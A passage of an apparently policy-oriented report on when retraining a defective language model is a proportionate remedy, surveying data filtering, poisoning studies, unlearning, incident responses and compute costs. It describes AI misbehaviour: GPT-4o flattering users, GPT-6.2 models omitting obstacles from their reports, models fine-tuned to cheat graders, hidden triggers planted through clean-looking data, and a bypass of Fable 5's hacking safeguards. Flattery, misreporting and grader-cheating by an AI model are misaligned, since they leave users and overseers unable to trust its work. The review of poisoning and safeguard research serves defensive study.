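A regulator that orders retraining instead of a filter or a round of fine-tuning needs reason to expect the retrained model to do better. If the new model will have the same defect, the order fails the first step of the proportionality test. Retraining has worked well for removing factual knowledge that developers can find in the data and delete, but less well for removing skills that overlap with useful ones. Removing bad examples to correct harmful tendencies has sometimes made a model easier to misuse.

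### Models that never learned about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and processed 550 billion tokens. To test for dangerous knowledge safely, the team used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics in virology and genetics.

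A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. A small classifier then read the other documents and decided which to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In tests, roughly half of what the word search caught was harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

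| Training data | Threat questions, options shown together | Threat questions, options scored separately | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter in pretraining, lighter filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models could not compare the options with each other, the filtered ones did little or no better than guessing, which would score about 25%. The filtered models lost little general ability, and one scored higher than the unfiltered model. The strict filter did lower the score on an exam covering 57 subjects by 1.7 percentage points.

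The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed, training them on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers over 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two specialised chips. The models resisted this training throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one such safeguard but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, so a customer could not undo this repair by accident.

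These results exceed those that *Beyond Data Filtering* reported for a model trained on filtered data, at about 300 million tokens against 92 million. The gap looks much larger in steps, of which *Beyond Data Filtering* reported 350, but the number of tokens in a step varies. The two teams also used different models and tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the harmless questions and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

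The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, and they did well when a question came with the summary of a paper containing the answer. A chatbot with web search could therefore regain much of the missing knowledge, at least where the material is easy to find. The team had more success with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted most attacks better than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

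For a model whose weights anyone can download, this is a good case for retraining, because a separate filter is easy to remove and lighter changes to the weights don't last. The case is weaker for a hosted chatbot with search, which would still need a filter after retraining. Because the models can use text supplied to them, a developer that hosts its model could let verified researchers use it with a database of the removed material, which would reduce the burden of retraining on legitimate users.

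### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that overlap

Hacking skill is harder to filter out of training data than facts about viruses, which appear in a limited set of documents, because hacking draws on general programming, which most developers want their models to learn. The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

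*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the increase in tasks solved since K3.

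Moonshot AI did not fully retrain the model, which probably explains part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still in the weights when the new training began. A model trained from scratch without security material might have done worse on the test, though it might also have learned much of the skill from ordinary code.

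Whether the cuts succeeded depends on their aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. For anyone who wanted a model that could not help with a cyberattack, the cuts failed, and a regulator with that aim could not have justified ordering them.

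### Finding the cause first

A model trained without harmful examples may still produce harmful answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of their models' training data. After safety training, those models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. The groups suggested that a model has to be able to recognise harmful behaviour before it can learn to refuse it.

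*Deep Ignorance* suggests that this explanation may hold for tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so filtering can keep it out of the model. This distinction is a hypothesis that fits a handful of studies on fairly small models, but it also agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on stories about villains did not reliably make models misaligned.

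A developer that misidentifies the cause of a defect will pay for a second model with the same defect and lose months it could have spent trying something else. This risk is greatest for a defect like ChatGPT's false accusation against Holmen, which may come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

Small trial runs can help choose between such explanations. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the computation. A developer could train two such models, one with the suspected cause and one without, using about 2% of the computation of the full run. If both invented crimes equally often, the developer would have good reason to delay the full run. But small models sometimes lack a defect that large ones have, so a trial in which neither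 model misbehaves is only weak evidence about the suspected cause.

Moonshot made this kind of comparison at full size when it tested its model with and without the security data. A regulator considering a retraining order could reasonably ask for one first, since it is the most direct evidence that retraining is suitable.

### Defects that pass through clean-looking data

Even a developer that knows the cause of a defect can fail to keep it out of the new training data. Developers often train new models partly on text written by older ones. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

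*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too, although the lists contain no visible reference to them. If the teacher's trait were harmful, screening the lists for harmful content would not detect it.

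Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A developer that fine-tunes an old checkpoint on text from the defective model meets that condition. Full retraining from new random weights has the advantage of avoiding the effect, though the new model can still copy any bad behaviour visible in the text.

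It is also unclear how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Clarke and colleagues did see a trait pass to a small model when they fine-tuned all its weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared with longer training. Cloud's team had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is uncertain whether those results involved LoRA.

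People can also write text specifically to pass a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic produced training data that passed safety screening but still made a small model misaligned. This was a deliberate stress test, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary data does the same. It does mean that a developer cannot treat a passed screen as proof that a dataset is safe to retrain on.

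### When adding good data makes things worse

Clarke and colleagues found that correcting a dataset by deleting the bad examples one can find and adding good ones can create a hidden defect. They instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

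In the original 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occurred together, so the data didn't show which of them went with German. The model mostly linked German to the task. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task, so the habit didn't appear there. The clean lists contained the task without the German influence, which left the name as the better explanation.

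The researchers express the idea in a simple formula. Let *n* be the number of poisoned examples, *m* the number of clean ones, and *q* a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The share of the trait that the student shows when a prompt contains the trigger is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)),

where *a* and *c* stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, near the measured figure. If the developer then finds and deletes 90% of the poisoned examples, the formula still gives about 25%, and it takes a 99% deletion to bring the share back to 3%. The experiments roughly agree, since with 100,000 clean lists the model began to pick up the habit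 from about 500 poisoned ones.

Answering in German is harmless, but the team got a similar result with misbehaviour. It fine-tuned the same model on examples of an assistant cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before any fine-tuning. The figure rose to 15.7% when honest answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the training set. Under the normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a developer that tested the model only that way would have missed the increase.

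This happens only when the clean data resembles the poisoned data. Replacing the honest answers with mathematics problems removed the effect, while replacing them with general instructions weakened it. The poisoned examples must also share a feature that the clean ones lack. That could happen by accident if all the bad examples came from one supplier or one older model and had the same template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features before mixing sources, but they have not tested this. They used small models, trained them mostly with LoRA, and did not test pretraining.

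Other researchers have found that clean data weakens a poison or makes no difference. The lesson for developers is to test the model trained on the whole corrected dataset, because checking each batch of data separately would have found no problem in either half of the German mixture. The tests should include prompts that resemble the source of the deleted examples.

### New defects from a new run

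K3.1 Pro also shows how a new round of training can fix one problem while creating a danger. On Moonshot's test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3%, as Constantin reports, while the hacking score more than doubled. If Moonshot had retrained K3 only to stop it inventing facts, it would have had to deal with a model much more capable of hacking.

Corrected data can have side effects. A strict filter removes a lot of harmless text, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues warn that the loss may change a model in ways that standard tests do not cover. Chance differences between training runs can also add faults. Users have found many of the old model's faults over months of use, but the new model has only been through the developer's tests. A developer should therefore keep the old model ready for a rollback, unless the law forbids its use, and release the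 new one to a small share of users first.

### Repeating only part of the training

A developer can often avoid repeating the whole of training. The shares of computing below compare three options with full retraining.

| Option | What the developer repeats | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded training with 20 shards | Each shard that held offending data | 5% for one item, about 40% for ten scattered items |
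| Restart from the end of pretraining | The later stages | About 8% in the *K2-Horizon* example, plus fine-tuning |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Training a damaged or new model on the repaired model's outputs | 60–80% in tests on small models |

In sharded training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer divides the data into separate portions, or shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With *S* shards and *k* items scattered at random, the expected share of the full retraining work is 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ. For 20 shards this is 5% for one item and 40% for ten, but over 99% for a hundred, so the saving almost disappears when many people ask for deletion at once.

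The drawback of sharding is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the developer has to run all 20 models to answer a question. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe exact unlearning methods as impractical for large language models.

Restarting from a checkpoint needs no such preparation. For the *K2-Horizon* models, repeating the stage after pretraining would take about 8% of the computation if every token required the same amount. The share is higher for developers that use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro.

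The saving is much smaller when the offending data was in pretraining, because the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the first copy. If *k* copies lie at random points in the run, the developer must repeat *k*/(*k* + 1) of the run on average, which is half for a single copy and 90% for nine.

When the defect is a tendency, it may be best to correct it in the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro kept K3's pretraining and still made far fewer false claims on prompts that Moonshot had chosen to be difficult. Too much else changed between the two models to say which part of the new training was responsible, but the result is a reason to try a restart in a case like Holmen's before paying for a new model.

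In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Lee and colleagues' first experiment explains why this can make unlearning last. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English one. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English model learned it, so it must have kept the language in its weights. A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same English outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any.

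A developer with a defective model has no clean model to train a replacement from. The team therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability, then trained a new model on the resulting model's outputs. The new model learned the behaviour shown in those outputs but mostly did not acquire the suppressed ability. The developer does not have to sort its whole dataset to use this method, because the unlearning step needed labelled examples equal to only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

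To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting again from random weights. If θ is the set of weights and *N* is random noise, the damaged weights are (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*. The developer chooses α, from 0 (the model is left intact) to 1 (noise replaces all its weights), and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computation.

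Those figures come from very small models that were made to forget Korean or multiplication and division. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the method also slowed the return of knowledge about biological weapons and hacking, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. The team thinks this happened because it could afford to repair the model with only a tiny fraction of the original amount of training data. A saving of 20–40% is also modest for a developer that cannot afford full retraining. The method is most attractive to a developer that already planned to distil its model, as many do to produce a smaller and cheaper version, because the only extra cost is the unlearning.

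Lee and colleagues tested removing abilities but not tendencies. If a chatbot has a habit of inventing crimes, a student model trained on its answers would copy the habit unless unlearning had already stopped it from appearing in those answers. A partly damaged student also keeps some of its teacher's weights, which might allow subliminal learning.

Developers can also prepare during training to remove dangerous knowledge later. The approach in *Beyond Data Filtering*, as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes it, confines that knowledge to a subset of the model's weights, which makes it easy to remove. The developer has to choose the topic before training begins, so this would help remove knowledge of biological weapons but wouldn't fix a defect that nobody had foreseen.

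## What developers did after finding defects in deployed models

Developers' conduct offers further evidence of which repairs are practical. After finding a defect in a deployed model, they have mostly restricted the model, returned to an earlier version, changed its instructions or added a filter. They have tended to leave deeper repairs to the next model. No developer of a large language model appears to have publicly reported retraining a deployed one from scratch to remove a defect. But developers seldom publish their repairs, so the public record is an incomplete guide to what their engineers do.

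### Counts of responses to AI incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of controversies involving AI and algorithms. They developed ten categories of response by hand from 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo to apply them to the whole set. An incident could fall into several categories.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
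|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11.4% |
| Fine or other punishment | 114 | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |

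Retraining has no separate category and would count as a design change, as would a new safeguard. Even if all 112 design changes had been retraining, its share would be only about one in ten. In one change that was close to retraining, LinkedIn reduced gender bias in an algorithm that predicted names by adding more varied name data.

These figures are approximate because GPT-4 Turbo identified the actions correctly 87% of the time in a check against human coders. Errors distort the counts of rare responses most. If 1,000 incidents included 60 real design changes, and the model identified all 60 but also mislabeled 5% of the other 940 as design changes, the count would be 107, nearly twice the true number.

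Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a larger sample of 9,705 entries from three repositories, with one news article for each. They found a reported response in about 71% of the entries and classified 6,893 of them under 32 subcategories. Depending on the repository, restrictions on a system or its use appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, and legal or regulatory action in 33.5% to 44.6%. None of the subcategories is for retraining. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Xiao and colleagues included incidents with no response. The studies also overlap, since both draw on AIAAIC.

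Both studies depend largely on press reports. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that retraining and fine-tuning usually go unpublished, whereas lawsuits and fines are public, so their figures understate technical repairs by an unknown amount. They also counted promised actions along with completed ones, so the figures may include repairs that were never made.

One of the two entries about Arve Hjalmar Holmen is an example of how such a count can go wrong. It is labeled as reporting a restriction, but the restriction in that article was Apple's suspension of its news summaries in the UK, which had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

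Therefore, neither study can show how often developers retrain models after finding defects. Individual cases are more informative because the cause of the defect is sometimes known, so one can ask whether retraining would have helped.

### Galactica and GPT-4o

Meta launched Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million examples of scientific content, but users soon got it to write false papers and an encyclopaedia article about bears in space. The likely cause was language models' ordinary tendency to produce plausible text, made worse by presenting Galactica as a scientific assistant. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days and did not bring it back, but researchers could still obtain the weights.

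OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, then rolled it back that month after users found that the model now flattered them and endorsed bad decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the release tests did not measure sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version.

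OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began rolling the model back to an earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours and left any flattery in that earlier version unchanged.

### Changed instructions at xAI and OpenAI

xAI has repeatedly repaired its chatbot Grok without announcing retraining. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. It reversed the change, published the instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

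In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said an update to code outside the model had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It removed that code and apologised. Within days users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions again.

A different defect came to light around the start of 2026, when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, who could still make the same pictures. About a week later, it announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In February 2026, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes produce sexualised images of people, even when told that the people shown had not consented.

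If xAI's explanations are right, retraining would have been the wrong fix for the two most notorious text failures, because a new model given the same instructions might have behaved the same way. Outsiders cannot check those explanations, though. The run of scandals also suggests a shared weakness in how xAI tests changes before release, which neither retraining nor new instructions would correct.

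OpenAI used instructions to reduce a defect it knew about at release. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. A user might then believe that a task was complete when it wasn't. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced the omissions. The instructions were ready at launch but apply only in Codex, so a customer running the same models in other software would need similar ones.

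### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most severe measure any government has imposed on a deployed language model followed a defect that the model's developer considered minor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable was released to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work.

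Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to US officials on the evening of 11 June. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first.

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order barring foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using either model. The company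 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government gave several reasons for the export controls. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that the bypass was said to have opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that a senior official faulted the company's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to the company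 denied any refusal. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that withdrawing Fable would take little away from attackers, because the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, eight other models all reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

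Independent experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions people defending software would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

If weaker models could do the same work, suspending Fable did little for security while depriving every user of the model, and that is hard to defend as proportionate. But Anthropic's tests reproduced one demonstration, which doesn't prove that the bypass could do nothing more on a harder target. Officials who believed on 12 June that the bypass had unlocked Mythos's full abilities had a reasonable case for a short pause while they checked, though that case weakened as the evidence came in.

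Anthropic repaired the defect by training a new classifier as a filter. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would block a new one.

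The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

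The order's aim was never clearly stated, so nobody could judge whether a lighter measure would have achieved it as well. A new classifier on Fable addresses the complaint about the bypass, but it doesn't keep the wrong people from getting access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order with that concern too. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

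The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Export control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not control. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, explicitly provides for restricting or recalling a model.

The safeguard that was supposed to keep the public from using Fable's ability to find and exploit software flaws failed. Fable had not acquired a new harmful tendency. Anthropic knew about the ability before release, and Mythos customers wanted the model for it. Retraining the underlying model would have been a poor answer because the fault was in a separate program, and retraining might have removed a skill that defenders needed. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a developer can replace a filter, but it has little bearing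 on defects in the weights.

### Anthropic's criteria for severity

The dispute over Fable arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a developer or government has to act. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts can work much faster |
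| Breadth | The technique works only for narrow targets | The technique works for many attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain. It might score higher on ease, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The proposal does not specify how to combine the two scores, so two people could apply it honestly and still disagree about Fable.

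Capability gain depends on when it is measured. IT Brief New Zealand describes the draft's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but a model that finds it today would not help them at all, because ordinary scanners can find it.

This resembles Judge Hand's comparison of each added precaution with the harm it prevents. It is sensible for a single decision, but over many decisions it can let danger build up. If each new model makes attackers 10% more capable than the last one did, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet after ten releases attackers are about 2.6 times as capable as when they started. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed earlier date.

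The criteria suit abilities that people misuse but would work badly for a model's harmful tendencies. ChatGPT's story about Holmen gave nobody a new capability, and a reader could come across it without trying to bypass anything. The severity of such a defect depends on how often the model makes similar accusations, how believable they are and what happens to the people accused. The criteria also do not determine the remedy. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations immediately for the most serious bypasses, but a high score does not show whether a filter will be enough.

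### Retraining and repair through the next model

The clearest example of developers correcting a deployed model with new training data involves much smaller systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Microsoft responded by expanding and revising its training data. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ had all released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

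It is unclear whether any of these companies retrained a model from scratch. Their task was also far easier than repairing a chatbot, because a face classifier has one job, costs little to train, and gives answers that are either right or wrong. Publicity seems to have mattered too, because the follow-up found error rates of over 20% on darker-skinned women in products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested.

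Earlier versions of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, could produce explicit pictures, so the company removed adult images from the training data and trained version 2.0, released in November 2022, from scratch. The filter also discarded many non-explicit pictures of people, and users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1, which it had fine-tuned on less strictly filtered data. This is only a partial example of retraining to fix a defect, because version 2.0 was a new product with other changes and people could still use the older weights.

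More often, a developer restricts the old model and waits for the new one. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Within days it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. It restored the feature about six months later with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers. The fault was probably in the tuning, so fixing it may not have required a new model, but the release was a convenient time to restore the feature.

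OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's remaining flattery in a similar way, but didn't restrict the old model in the meantime. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies in a targeted test had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, but so many users protested that it restored the model for subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some users were attached to the warmth that others considered a defect, so replacing a model can burden users even when its successor scores better.

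Waiting to fix a defect in the next model adds little to the cost of training, but the wait can be longer than the time between releases. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and finalizes its training data three months before each release. A defect found at a random time waits an average of two months for the next data deadline, then three more for the release. During those five months, the defect can harm people unless a filter or restriction prevents it.

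### What common practice can prove

A developer sued over a defect might argue that it did what every other developer does. American courts treat such evidence as relevant but not decisive, largely because of another of Judge Hand's tug cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The crews would have heard the weather warnings on a radio, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners responsible anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

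What developers have done is good evidence of what is feasible. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day, so a developer that kept a similar update deployed for months would need a good reason, such as a dangerous fault in the previous version. Anthropic built and tested a new classifier in less than three weeks. A company with comparable resources could hardly claim to need a year to build a filter for one known technique, though a small company might.

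The absence of retraining from the public record proves little. Engineers may have retrained models without announcing it. Developers also share an interest in avoiding the expense, so their agreement is weak evidence that it would be excessive. In most cases where the cause is known, retraining would have been the wrong remedy. According to xAI, Grok's worst replies came from instructions and surrounding code. GPT-4o's flattery came from a recent update, and Fable's bypass came from a filter. Lighter repairs were sensible for those defects, but they set no precedent for a defect that entered during pretraining and that lighter repairs have failed to remove.

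Holmen's case may be closer to that description. OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to search, and other developers have done the same, so a court could safely conclude that search is a practical precaution. To decide whether it was enough, the court would need to know how often ChatGPT accuses innocent people of crimes when it searches and when it doesn't.

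## What retraining costs and how it compares with other remedies

A court or regulator choosing between retraining and a filter needs to know what each would cost, but developers seldom publish either figure. Computing is the largest part of the cost of retraining, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations and the rent for the chips that perform them. For a leading model of 2026, computing probably costs between $100 million and $250 million. Whether this is too much depends on how much more harm retraining would prevent than a cheaper repair would.

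### The computing bill

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) adds that the figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many models used "considerably less".

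Suppose that a model needed the full 10²⁶ operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The sum is then:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours;
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million.

The assumed speed is reasonable for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Its theoretical maximum is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers have usually trained with, but in a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Training with less precise numbers would cut the bill by about half, because it roughly doubles the speed of older chips, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN.

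The assumed price is a little low. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price, from only 36 listings, was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same run would cost $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second. A developer renting tens of thousands of chips for months would probably pay less than the advertised price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, so rents may be falling again.

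Lower prices for using AI are not evidence that training has become cheaper. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that AI token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year.

Some models would cost much more to retrain. Nesov thinks Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶, as he assumes, repeating the run would cost about $420 million at $2 an hour or $570 million at $2.74. Retraining a model that took 10²⁵ would cost $14 million to $19 million, so whether retraining is ruinously expensive depends on the size of the model.

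The developer also has to repeat reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what a model can do. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer that repeated only the pretraining would therefore have a much less capable replacement. These figures also make a restart from a later checkpoint more attractive, because they suggest that a developer can change a model a great deal without repeating its pretraining.

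### Staff, testing, delay and energy

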